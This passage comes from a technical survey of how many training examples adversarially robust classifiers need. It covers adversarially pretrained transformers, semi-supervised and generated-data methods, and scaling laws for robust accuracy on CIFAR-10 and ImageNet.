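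Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on photographs from Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256, which contain 200 and 256 object classes. In each test task, the model had to distinguish two classes absent from pretraining, given 50 unaltered examples of each. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

| Pretraining | Tiny ImageNet, unaltered | Tiny ImageNet, attacked | Caltech-256, unaltered | Caltech-256, attacked |
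|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% | 74.6% | 62.4% |

Adversarial pretraining made a large difference on both datasets, although the models never saw an attacked example of the new classes. But always giving the same answer would score 50% on these two-way tasks, so the result for Tiny ImageNet is barely useful. The adversary also altered a 512-number summary of each image rather than its pixels. The experiment shows that some robustness transfers, but because every prompt contained 100 examples, it doesn't show how many examples this saves.

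### What a single layer learns

*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) uses a simpler model, a one-layer linear transformer, to show how adversarial pretraining changes the use of the prompt. In each pretraining task, one input coordinate equals the label and all the others correlate with it only weakly. The position of the strong coordinate changes from task to task, so no fixed set of weights is robust on all of them.

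After ordinary pretraining, the model adds up all the coordinates of the query with equal weight. After adversarial pretraining, it weights each coordinate roughly by how strongly that coordinate agreed with the labels in the prompt. A clue of size $\alpha$ then contributes about $\alpha^2$ to the score instead of $\alpha$, so strong clues count for much more relative to faint ones. Suppose strong clues have size 160/255, faint ones have size 8/255, and the adversary can shift each coordinate by about the size of a faint clue. Ignoring constant factors, the ordinary model becomes vulnerable once faint clues outnumber strong ones by 20 to 1, while the adversarially pretrained model withstands ratios up to 400 to 1.

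One layer is not always enough. Suppose a task has 10,001 coordinates, one strong and the others no larger than 0.1, and an adversary can shift each coordinate by 0.08. The best result of adversarial pretraining is then a model with all its parameters set to zero, which makes no prediction. Yet a simple rule that follows the sign of the largest coordinate withstands every shift below 0.5. The failure comes from the architecture, so more pretraining tasks of the same kind would not fix it.

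Kumano and colleagues also found that adversarial pretraining can raise the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy. They consider tasks in which the strong clue is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, while the faint clues are always right. When the number of examples in the prompt, $N$, is small, the ordinary model's chance of failure falls exponentially in $N$. The adversarially pretrained model's falls no faster than $1/\sqrt N$, because it relies on the strong clue and needs many examples to learn which label that clue indicates.

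Their tests on real images, again with two classes at a time, gave mixed results. On MNIST, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 4% to 72% and lowered standard accuracy by one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under attack from 21% to 34%, which is worse than always predicting the same class.

All these results assume that the adversary does not alter the examples in the prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks that do. Longer prompts made its eight-layer transformers more robust when the adversary could alter a fixed number of examples, but not when it could alter a fixed proportion of them.

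### Building a classifier on a pretrained representation

Developers often adapt a pretrained network by keeping its parameters fixed and training a new linear layer on its output. The output $g(x)$ is the network's representation of the input, and the new classifier computes the scores $f(x)=Wg(x)$. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that a stable representation limits how much damage an attack can do to such a classifier. On any set of $n$ inputs,

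$$\text{adversarial loss} - \text{standard loss} \;\le\; C\,\ell(W)\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\delta}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|,$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the allowed alterations, $C$ measures how quickly the loss changes with the scores, and $\ell(W)$ measures the size of the new layer's weights. The average on the right is the sensitivity of the representation.

A related condition applies to single inputs. For each rival class, the relevant ratio is the predicted class's lead in score divided by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. No attack can change the prediction if attacks always move the representation by less than the smallest of these ratios.

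For example, if the predicted class scores 2 higher than the only other class and their weight vectors are 3 apart, the prediction won't change as long as the representation moves by less than 2/3. In both results, a classifier can be robust without meeting the condition.

Nern and colleagues tested the bound with two adversarially pretrained image models and three new tasks. The bound always held, but the sensitivity was 12 to 55 times larger than the loss difference required it to be. It also varied greatly between tasks. For the model pretrained on ImageNet, the sensitivity was 2.75 on the scene photographs of Intel Image and 53.2 on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. Attacks raised the loss by 0.14 on the scenes and by 9.4 on the clothing. Robustness from pretraining can therefore be lost when the new inputs look very different from the old ones. Measuring the sensitivity requires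 no labels, so a developer can check for this problem before paying for labelled examples.

These bounds do not count examples. Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, do so for a procedure with two stages. Adversarial training on $t$ source tasks, with $n$ examples each, first produces a representation that turns $d$ input values into $k$ numbers. Adversarial training on $m$ examples of the new task then fits a predictor on top of it. The excess adversarial loss on the new task is at most of order

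$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,C_F}{n}+\frac{d\,C_H}{nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{k\,C_F}{m}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and constants that describe how well the source tasks cover the new one. $C_F$ and $C_H$ measure the complexity of the predictors and of the possible representations.

Only the last term depends on examples from the new task, and it contains $k$ instead of $d$. For images with 3,072 values and a representation of 512 numbers, the number of task examples that is enough for the guarantee is six times smaller than it would be with $d$. The proof replaces each example with a fine grid of its altered versions. The grid's size grows exponentially with the dimension, and the bound includes the logarithm of that size. Once the representation is fixed, the grid needs to cover only $k$ dimensions.

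Without an adversary, neither factor would appear. Pretraining reduces the extra data the bound requires for the new task from a factor of $d$ to a factor of $k$, but the factor of $d$ still applies to the pretraining data. These are upper bounds, so the true requirements may be lower. They assume that all the tasks have the same distribution of inputs and share a good representation. If some predictor on that representation has zero robust loss, the last term improves to order $k\,C_F/m$, so halving the excess loss takes twice as many task examples instead of four times as many.

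### Must the pretraining itself be adversarial?

Ordinary pretraining failed in Kumano's model, where the parameters stayed fixed afterwards, but it can be enough if a later stage includes adversarial examples. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, found that a two-layer network already learns a large part of the robust features through ordinary training, and that adversarial training only has to remove a small impurity from each feature.

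*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu, 2024) gives conditions under which a small number of attacked examples can be enough. In its regression tasks, the target depends on only $k$ of the input's $d$ directions, and the adversary can move the input by a fixed Euclidean distance. If the relevant directions are statistically independent of the others, the best robust predictor uses the same $k$ directions as the best ordinary one. Relying on any other direction would not improve the prediction and would give the adversary another way to change it.

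Ordinary training can therefore find the relevant directions, and then only the network's last layer has to be trained on attacked inputs. The number of examples needed for this second stage does not depend on $d$. When the target is a polynomial of a single direction, the first stage takes on the order of $d$ examples, so a tenfold increase in dimension requires about ten times as many ordinary examples but no additional attacked ones. But for general targets, the number of examples needed for the second stage can grow very quickly with $k$.

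This is consistent with Kumano's gap of order $\sqrt d$. In that theorem, the adversary's reach grows with the dimension and almost cancels the signal, so a slight error in direction ruins robustness. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues keep the adversary's reach fixed. Their ordinary learner also needs many examples to find the direction, whereas Kumano's needs only one. In their setting, a robust learner can reuse what the ordinary learner found from those many examples.

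The attacked examples can also all go into pretraining. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies inputs that mix a few active features out of many possible ones. After ordinary pretraining, a hidden unit may respond to several features. When one of them activates the unit, the adversary can also use the others to change the unit's output, even though they are absent from the input. Adversarial pretraining favours units that respond to a single feature, so the adversary can use only the features that are present. If every unit responds to only one feature, fine-tuning on unaltered examples is enough for robustness on the new task.

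The task then requires no attacked examples, but the adversarial pretraining still takes extra compute. To indicate how much, Xing and colleagues cite a standard image network that takes one hour to train on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and 20 hours with adversarial training.

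## Can unlabelled or generated data stand in for labelled examples?

The bounds so far have mostly counted labelled examples, but much of what a robust classifier has to learn does not depend on labels. If an altered input fools a classifier, then either the classifier was already wrong about the original input, or its answer changed between the two. Therefore

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{std}}(f)+\Pr\,[\,\exists\,x'\in B(x): f(x')\neq f(x)\,].$$

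The last term, the instability of $f$, does not contain the correct label $y$, so a learner can estimate and reduce it with unlabelled inputs. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) used this split to bound robust error by the instability plus an ordinary generalization bound for labelled data.

Instability, where an attack changes the classifier's answer, often accounts for more of the robust error than mistakes on unaltered images do. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, cite the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which is right on 87% of unaltered images but only 46% of attacked ones. Its robust error is therefore 54%, of which 13 points are standard error and 41 are instability. Some labels are still necessary, since a classifier that always gives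 the same answer is perfectly stable without being accurate.

### One label in the Gaussian model

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, turned this idea into a method called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled inputs. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets with a robust method such as adversarial training.

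In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, both training steps are averages. In the earlier example with $10^8$ coordinates, averaging needed about 190 labelled examples to reach 1% robust error. A classifier built from one labelled example gives the wrong pseudo-label to about 0.6% of new inputs. Each wrong pseudo-label subtracts the class centre from the average instead of adding it. At that error rate, the signal in the average shrinks by about 1.2% but its direction hardly changes, so one labelled example and just under 200 unlabelled ones are enough to reach the same robust error. Even if 40% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, a fifth of the signal would remain, and the learner would need about 25 times as many unlabelled examples but no more labels.

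Carmon and colleagues prove that, in this model, the number of labels that gives nontrivial standard accuracy is also enough for 0.1% robust error, given sufficient unlabelled data. Their theorems require more unlabelled examples than their supervised guarantee requires labelled ones, by a constant factor of 72, but the calculation above suggests that the true factor is much smaller. Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result with a single label. Zhai and colleagues instead find the line along which the unlabelled inputs vary most and use one label to decide which end belongs to class $+1$. Their guarantee requires on the order of $d$ unlabelled examples instead of $\sqrt d$.

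These results are consistent with the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues. Removing labels from a dataset cannot make it more informative, so the bound applies to the total number of examples, labelled or not.

The unlabelled inputs must also be relevant. Carmon and colleagues consider a dataset in which only a share $\alpha$ of the inputs contains signal and the rest are noise. Their guarantee then requires $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant inputs, and so $1/\alpha^2$ times as many inputs in total. For example, if half the inputs are irrelevant, the learner needs four times as many.

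### Fewer labels in the worst case, but not fewer examples

Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, asked how far this saving extends beyond Gaussian data. Their answer uses a variant of the VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}_U$. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers in $H$ can label in every possible way while giving all the allowed alterations of each input the same label. This condition means $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is never larger than the ordinary VC dimension $d$, and it can be far smaller. For linear classifiers on inputs of length at most 1, with an adversary who can move each input a distance $\gamma$, $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is about $1/\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$ that is about 100, whether the inputs have a thousand coordinates or a million.

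In the realizable setting, the number of labels needed is of order $\mathrm{VC}_U/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. On some classes, a constant number of labels suffices where supervised learning needs $n$, for arbitrarily large $n$. Ordinary PAC learning has no comparable saving. But the total number of examples, labelled and unlabelled, must still be at least the best known lower bound for supervised robust learning, unless the learner already knows the distribution of inputs. Unlabelled data therefore reduce the number of labels needed but not the total number of examples (substitution (e) in the first section).

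The learner that achieves this has the same structure as robust self-training. It first learns a classifier with low standard error from the labelled data, then uses it to pseudo-label the unlabelled data, and then runs any supervised robust learner on the pseudo-labelled data. With Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic learner in the last step, the method needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ unlabelled examples.

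The saving is less certain when no classifier in $H$ is perfectly robust. Suppose the best one has a robust error of 10%. Attias and colleagues prove that a learner with few labels can guarantee an error of about 30%, but that on some classes no such learner can get below about 15%. Getting arbitrarily close to 10% takes as many labels as the lower bound for supervised learning, even if the learner knows the distribution of inputs exactly. This probably applies to image classifiers, since nobody has trained one that is fully robust on a dataset like CIFAR-10.

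### What happens when researchers remove the labels

The simplest experiment is to hide most of the labels in a dataset and measure how much of their benefit remains. The table shows accuracy under attack in four such experiments. The attacks differ, so accuracies are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images added | With labels for all images | Share of the gain recovered |
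|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled (Uesato and colleagues) | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled (Uesato and colleagues) | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |
| SVHN, 73,000 labelled and 531,000 unlabelled (Carmon and colleagues) | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 labelled and 40,000 unlabelled (Zhai and colleagues) | 37.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 40% |

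Uesato and colleagues report an improvement of 21.7 points on CIFAR-10 and describe it as over 95% of the improvement that labels would have given. The figure calculated from their accuracies is 94%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

The much smaller gain in the last row may come from the training method. Zhai and colleagues used the network's current predictions as pseudo-labels throughout adversarial training, whereas the other two groups trained a separate ordinary classifier to produce them. Zhai and colleagues also had to give the unlabelled images a low weight. Robust accuracy was still rising with the weight, but training became unstable at higher weights.

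Mistakes in the pseudo-labels do little damage to robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues varied the error rate of the classifier that produced the pseudo-labels, and robust accuracy stayed roughly flat as that rate rose from 7% to 23%. With 48% of the pseudo-labels wrong, the final network was still 6.3 points more robust than one trained on the labelled images alone. Standard accuracy, by contrast, fell almost one point for every additional point of pseudo-label error. This fits the split at the start of the section, since an image with the wrong label can still train a network to give the same answer when the image changes slightly.

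### Images from other sources

In practice, the extra images rarely come from the same source as the labelled ones, though Carmon and colleagues took theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of web images from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They selected 500,000 images with a classifier trained to recognize the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else. Adding these to the full CIFAR-10 training set raised robust accuracy to 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method, and adding 100,000 gave about half of the gain. With the 500,000 unlabelled images, 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels were enough to beat adversarial training on all 50,000 labelled images. But when they used ordinary training in the last step, the network classified 96.4% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The extra images thus help only if the network trains on attacked versions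 of them, which takes extra computation.

Uesato and colleagues filtered the same collection less strictly, and their results also depended on network size. Against their strongest attack, the best earlier network had 52.6% robust accuracy. Adding 200,000 images raised this to only 53.4% for a network of the same depth, 34 layers, but to 56.3% for one with 106 layers. The smaller networks had low robust accuracy even on the training images, which suggests they were too small to fit so much attacked data. With 500,000 images, the 34-layer network's robust accuracy fell to 49.0%, probably because many of the added images belonged to none of the ten classes.

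Image collections that are easier to gather also work, though less well. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gathered 500,000 images in a few hours by typing keywords into a search engine. The predictions of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 matched the keywords for only 68% of the images. With these images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.8%, between the 55.4% and 62.5% above.

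Deng and colleagues also give conditions under which unlabelled data from another source help. In a generalized Gaussian model, the unlabelled data have their own pair of class centres. If each is close enough to the corresponding original centre (the limit is at most a quarter of the distance between the unlabelled centres), a constant number of labels and roughly $\sqrt d$ unlabelled examples are enough for 1% robust error. If the centres can be displaced by half that distance or more, the worst-case robust error is at least 49%, about the same as guessing. Data from a more distant source can still help identify which features matter. If only $m$ of the $d$ coordinates distinguish the classes, and they are the same in both sources, the number of labelled examples needed falls from order $\sqrt d$ to order $\sqrt m$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $10^8$ coordinates of which 10,000 matter,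 this reduces the number of labels a hundredfold.

### Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet

Another option is to use a large dataset that already has labels, but for a different task. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a network on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with images shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10's. They then fine-tuned it adversarially for five passes through the target dataset. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training from scratch. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it was 33.5%, compared with 24.3%. Standard accuracy was almost unchanged on both.

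The robustness depended little on having seen the same kinds of object. In a smaller network, removing the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by only about one point. Much of the robustness was already in the pretrained representation, since adversarially training only the last layer gave 46.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, ordinary pretraining gave no substantial robustness, and neither did training against attacks that aimed for one particular wrong class.

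The 11.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 probably overstates how much the ImageNet images helped. A stronger attack, restarted 1,000 times per image, lowered the pretrained network's accuracy from 57.4% to 52.9%. The 45.8% baseline was also weak, because adversarial training from scratch had run too long.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) discovered this problem in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* by tracking robust test error throughout training. On CIFAR-10, the error fell to 43.2% soon after the 100th pass through the data and then rose to 51.4%, even as the robust loss on the training images kept falling. Large networks seldom get worse on test data in this way during ordinary training. Stopping early gave standard adversarial training about the same robustness as newer methods that had seemed much better.

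On every dataset tested, robust test error reached a low point and then rose before training ended. Against an adversary that can change each pixel only by a limited amount, the rise was 6.6 points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet. Changing the size of the network did not prevent it, and regularization and standard data augmentation did no better than stopping early. Only adding unlabelled images gave a more robust network than early stopping did, and only at some points in training, as the results fluctuated a great deal.

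Robust overfitting suggests that these datasets are too small for adversarial training, because the network can fit the attacked training images in ways that do not carry over to new ones. The evidence comes mainly from the remedy. A comparison across datasets fits this explanation less well, because ImageNet is by far the largest of the four and showed the largest rise. But ImageNet also has many more classes, and its results varied widely.

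### Images from generative models

A generative model can supply new images without anyone collecting them. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 million images from a diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then pseudo-labelled them with an ordinary classifier. A diffusion model produces images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Adversarial training on the original and generated images together raised the robust accuracy of their largest network from 57.1% to 66.1%. The best network trained with additional real images had reached 65.9%. Their smallest network improved from 50.6% to 58.5%, which made it more robust than the largest network trained without generated images.

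*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the generator with a newer one. With a medium-sized network, one million images from the newer generator gave about 63.4% robust accuracy, the same as 100 million from the older one. A larger network reached 70.7% with 50 million images, which is the CIFAR-10 figure that *Auto-ART* lists. Other researchers have since fitted scaling laws to adversarial training on generated images.

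It is not obvious why generated data should help, because a generator contains no information about the true distribution beyond its training images and the assumptions built into its design. Training a generator, sampling from it and then training a classifier on the samples amounts to a single learning algorithm applied to the original examples, so the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to the whole procedure. In their model, fitting a Gaussian to each class and drawing a million samples would only reproduce the averages of the original examples.

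On real images, the generator's design may be a source of prior knowledge, because it favours some ways of filling the space between training images over others. Gowal and colleagues gained 0.9 points even with a crude generator, a Gaussian fitted to the 5,000 training images of each class, which produces extremely blurry pictures. They argue that generated images need to cover the range of realistic images without duplicating the training set. Common augmentation methods don't do this. When the researchers blended pairs of training images, 90% of the results were closer to a training image than to any test image or other blend. Of the diffusion model's images, 29% were closest to a training image and another 29% were closest to a test image. Another generator had a better score for image quality but covered the test images slightly less well, and training on its images produced a less robust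 classifier.

Fresh images also allow longer training without robust overfitting, and Wang and colleagues report that their generated data eliminated the problem. Their best CIFAR-10 network trained for 2,000 passes of 50,000 images each, a fifth of them original and the rest generated. It therefore trained on each original image about 400 times but on each generated image fewer than two times on average. The earlier network with 57.1% robust accuracy had trained for 200 passes, so the improvement took about ten times as much adversarial training, plus the computation for the generator. Some of the apparent shortage of data on CIFAR-10 was therefore a weakness of the training method that more computation could partly overcome.

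On Tiny ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, robust accuracy was 21.6% without generated images. Adding images from a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised it to 23.4%, while using a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. More than four fifths of the total gain depended on images from outside the dataset. For ImageNet itself, Gowal and colleagues had no larger collection to use, and a generator trained on ImageNet added only 0.9 points.

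## Do larger image, speech and game-playing models need less adversarial training data?

The experiments in the previous section mostly changed the training images. To find out whether a larger network needs fewer images, researchers have to vary network size and the number of images independently. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did this on CIFAR-10 with 238 adversarial training runs.

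### A scaling law for adversarial training

The main experiments used eight wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters, trained on 5 million to 100 million generated images. Each network saw almost every image only once. The adversary could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

The images came from seven generators. Bartoldson and colleagues measured each generator's quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when the statistics match. The best generator had an FID of 1.65 and the worst 35.5.

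They then fitted a formula for the loss $L$ on attacked test images,

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E',$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, the second is the loss due to limited data, and $E'$ is what would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The fit gave $A = 6.69$, $\alpha = 0.24$ and $\beta = 0.23$. The other two constants depend on the FID, written here as $F$:

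$$B' = 9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28},\qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

Better images lower $E'$ and raise $B'$, so adding more of them brings a larger improvement. The formula also accurately predicted the loss for two generators whose images were not used to fit it.

This loss is not the same as robust error. It combines the loss on unaltered images with a penalty, weighted five times, for how much an attack changes the network's output. But it tracks robust accuracy closely. Bartoldson and colleagues convert one to the other with a straight line,

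$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L,$$

which explains 98% of the variance in their runs.

### How many images does a larger network save?

Solving the law for the number of images needed at a target loss gives

$$D = \left[\frac{B'}{L - E' - A/N^{\alpha}}\right]^{1/\beta}.$$

The table shows this formula's results for images from the best generator, for which $B' = 7.53$ and $E' = 0.561$. The constants come from Bartoldson and colleagues, who did not do this calculation themselves.

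| Target loss (robust accuracy) | 30 million parameters | 300 million | 3 billion | Unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (62%) | 11 million images | 4.1 million | 2.5 million | 1.4 million |
| 0.80 (66%) | 44 million | 12 million | 6.6 million | 3.3 million |
| 0.75 (70%) | 350 million | 51 million | 22 million | 9.1 million |

Enlarging the network from 30 million to 300 million parameters divides the number of images needed by 2.6 for the easiest target, 3.6 for the middle one and 6.9 for the hardest. The reductions are this large because $\beta$ is small, which makes the data term fall slowly as images are added. At a loss of 0.80, the size and data terms can add up to 0.239. The size term is 0.107 for the smaller network, which leaves 0.132 for data, and 0.062 for the larger one, which leaves 0.177. Allowing the data term to be a third larger cuts the number of images needed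 by almost three quarters.

Further growth saves less. Going from 300 million to 3 billion parameters divides the number of images by 1.6 to 2.3, depending on the target. Even a network of unlimited size would need at least

$$D_{\min} = \left[\frac{B'}{L-E'}\right]^{1/\beta},$$

which is the last column of the table. For the hardest target, this minimum is about 180 times the size of the original CIFAR-10 training set, and it grows without limit as the target approaches $E'$.

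Many of these numbers are extrapolations, since the largest fitted network had 316 million parameters and the smallest dataset had 5 million images. The constants are also rounded, which affects the absolute numbers more than the ratios between them. Bartoldson and colleagues' fit excludes networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because some of them did worse than the law predicted. A 30-million-parameter network may therefore need more images than the table gives for the two harder targets, and the saving from a larger network may be greater. Their alternative fit, which includes those runs, hardly changes the result, giving a saving of 3.5 instead of 3.6 for the middle target.

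This is direct evidence for meaning (a) in the first section, a fall in the absolute number of robust examples needed. It also supports (d), because the lowest loss that a network can reach with unlimited data, $E' + A/N^\alpha$, falls as the network grows. By this formula, robust accuracy can reach at most about 76% with 30 million parameters and about 79% with 300 million.

The law cannot show whether larger networks also learn faster from each example, because its two terms are added, so doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount at every network size. It does not show whether the ratio of robust to standard examples falls, as (b) requires, because Bartoldson and colleagues did not fit a matching law for ordinary training.

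In this calculation, the larger network takes about ten times as much computation per image, so its total computation is 3.8 times the smaller network's for the easiest target, 2.7 times for the middle one and 1.5 times for the hardest.

### Why larger networks usually get more data

Developers usually enlarge a network because they have more computing power and want the most robust network they can train with it, rarely just to match the robustness of a smaller one. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore looked for the combination of network size and amount of data that gave the lowest loss at each level of computation. With images from one of the better generators, the best network size grew as the 0.56 power of computation and the best number of images as the 0.43 power.

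Under these exponents, a network ten times larger should train on about six times as many images, which takes a budget about 60 times larger. The fitted formula for $L$ instead gives exponents of 0.48 and 0.52, which imply about twelve times as many images. The best number of images grows much more slowly with network size when the images are poor. With the worst generator, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, so a network ten times larger should train on only 2.3 times as many images.

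These results are consistent with the savings in the table. A larger network can replace some of the data needed to reach a fixed target, but when the budget grows and the target gets harder, the best plan uses both a larger network and more data.

The previous record holder on CIFAR-10, the 267-million-parameter network of Wang, Pang and colleagues, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images and reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one point higher. They also estimate that halving the size of an optimally sized network increases training computation by only about 10%. The smaller network needs about 2.2 times as many images, but it takes less computation to run after training. This can be a good tradeoff when images can be generated with little effort, but it would be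 a poor one if people had to write each example.

### The record and the plateau

With more compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 366-million-parameter network on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. It reached 73.71% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and 93.68% on unaltered images.

In April 2026, this network was still first on the CIFAR-10 list of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The second entry adds a filtering step, MeanSparse, to the same network. The filter raised accuracy against AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to it lowered accuracy to 73.10%, eliminating the apparent improvement.

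*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher result that is not on that list. Its largest vision transformer reached 74.97% against AutoAttack. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them with attention, the mechanism used in language models.

The same study compares a larger network with longer training. A medium-sized transformer reached 71.31% robust accuracy. Switching to the larger model raised this to 72.17%, while training the original for three times as long raised it to 72.52%. Each change took roughly three times the computation, so longer training improved accuracy slightly more for a similar amount of computation. The record came from training the larger model for five times as long. The longer runs used the same 50 million generated images, so this experiment does not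 measure how many distinct images either model needs.

The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts that robust accuracy will level off as training is scaled up. The plateau would be about 84% with the best actual generator and near 90% if generated images matched real ones perfectly, which corresponds to an $E'$ of 0.48. A second formula they fitted gives an $E'$ of 0.52 for perfect images, which would lower that plateau to about 87%. They estimate that even with perfect images, matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for their record run. That would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

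To find out why robust accuracy might level off below 100%, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network. Their average accuracy was about 64%, 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions of the same images. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

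The agreement is suggestive, but the two numbers measure different things. The attacks targeted the network rather than people, the human figure comes from three people who knew the dataset well, and the plateau depends on the formula used to fit the data.

There is stronger evidence that some attacked images no longer match their labels. The team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, found 727 of the 2,629 invalid for this reason. In some, the original object had become unrecognizable. In others, which made up 39% of the invalid images, it looked like a different object to both the network and most of the people, as when a horse looked like a dog. A shift of 8/255 per pixel can therefore change the right answer for at least 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, although the definition of robust error assumes it cannot. Without the invalid images, the record network's robust accuracy is 79.5%. The weaker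 attacks used in training also produce some invalid images, and adding more of these would not help because they teach the network a wrong answer.

### When more computation brings little

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 320 CIFAR-10 models with 36 million to 266 million parameters. The models differed in training loss, number of attack steps and length of training, and each was trained with either no generated images or one million. The best robust accuracy at each level of computation grew only as the 0.01 power of computation, so ten times as much computation would raise an accuracy of 60% to 61.4%.

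The law of Bartoldson and colleagues implies that a tenfold increase in computation would add about four percentage points to a starting accuracy of 66%. The results probably differ because the number of distinct images grows with the budget in their law, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues spent much of the extra computation on stronger attacks and repeated passes through at most about a million images. Consistent with this explanation, Debenedetti and colleagues also found that models trained with generated images improved much faster with computation than models trained without them, and that network size mattered more once those images were available.

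The 0.01 exponent is also sensitive to the training recipe. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a network that Gowal and colleagues had reported at 63.58%, they reached only 59.92%. That difference is more than twice the gain their law gives for ten times the computation.

They also note that ordinary accuracy grows much faster with computation than robust accuracy. If the same holds for data, scale would raise the number of examples needed for robust accuracy relative to the number needed for ordinary accuracy, as it does for Large A in the invented table. But the comparison uses other researchers' results for ordinary training, and it concerns computation, not the number of examples.

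### Adversarial training on a billion images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers on up to 1.3 billion images from the web, using captions in place of class labels. To reduce the computation, they began with small images and weak attacks, then trained briefly on full-sized images with stronger attacks.

The strong attacks were necessary only in this short final phase. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first phase doubled the computation but left robust accuracy at 52.5%. Without the final phase, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

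The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet when the adversary can change each pixel by up to 4/255. "Images processed" counts repeats, and computation is relative to the first row.

| Network | Distinct training images | Images processed | Computation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.3 million | 294 million | 1 | 52.5% |
| Large | 1.3 million | 294 million | 3 | 54.7% |
| Huge | 1.3 million | 294 million | 11 | 54.9% |
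| Large | 13 million | 294 million | 3 | 56.1% |
| Large | 13 million | 827 million | 7 | 58.3% |
| Huge | 13 million | 827 million | 16 | 60.5% |
| Large | 400 million | 2.6 billion | 18 | 62.2% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 77 | 68.2% |

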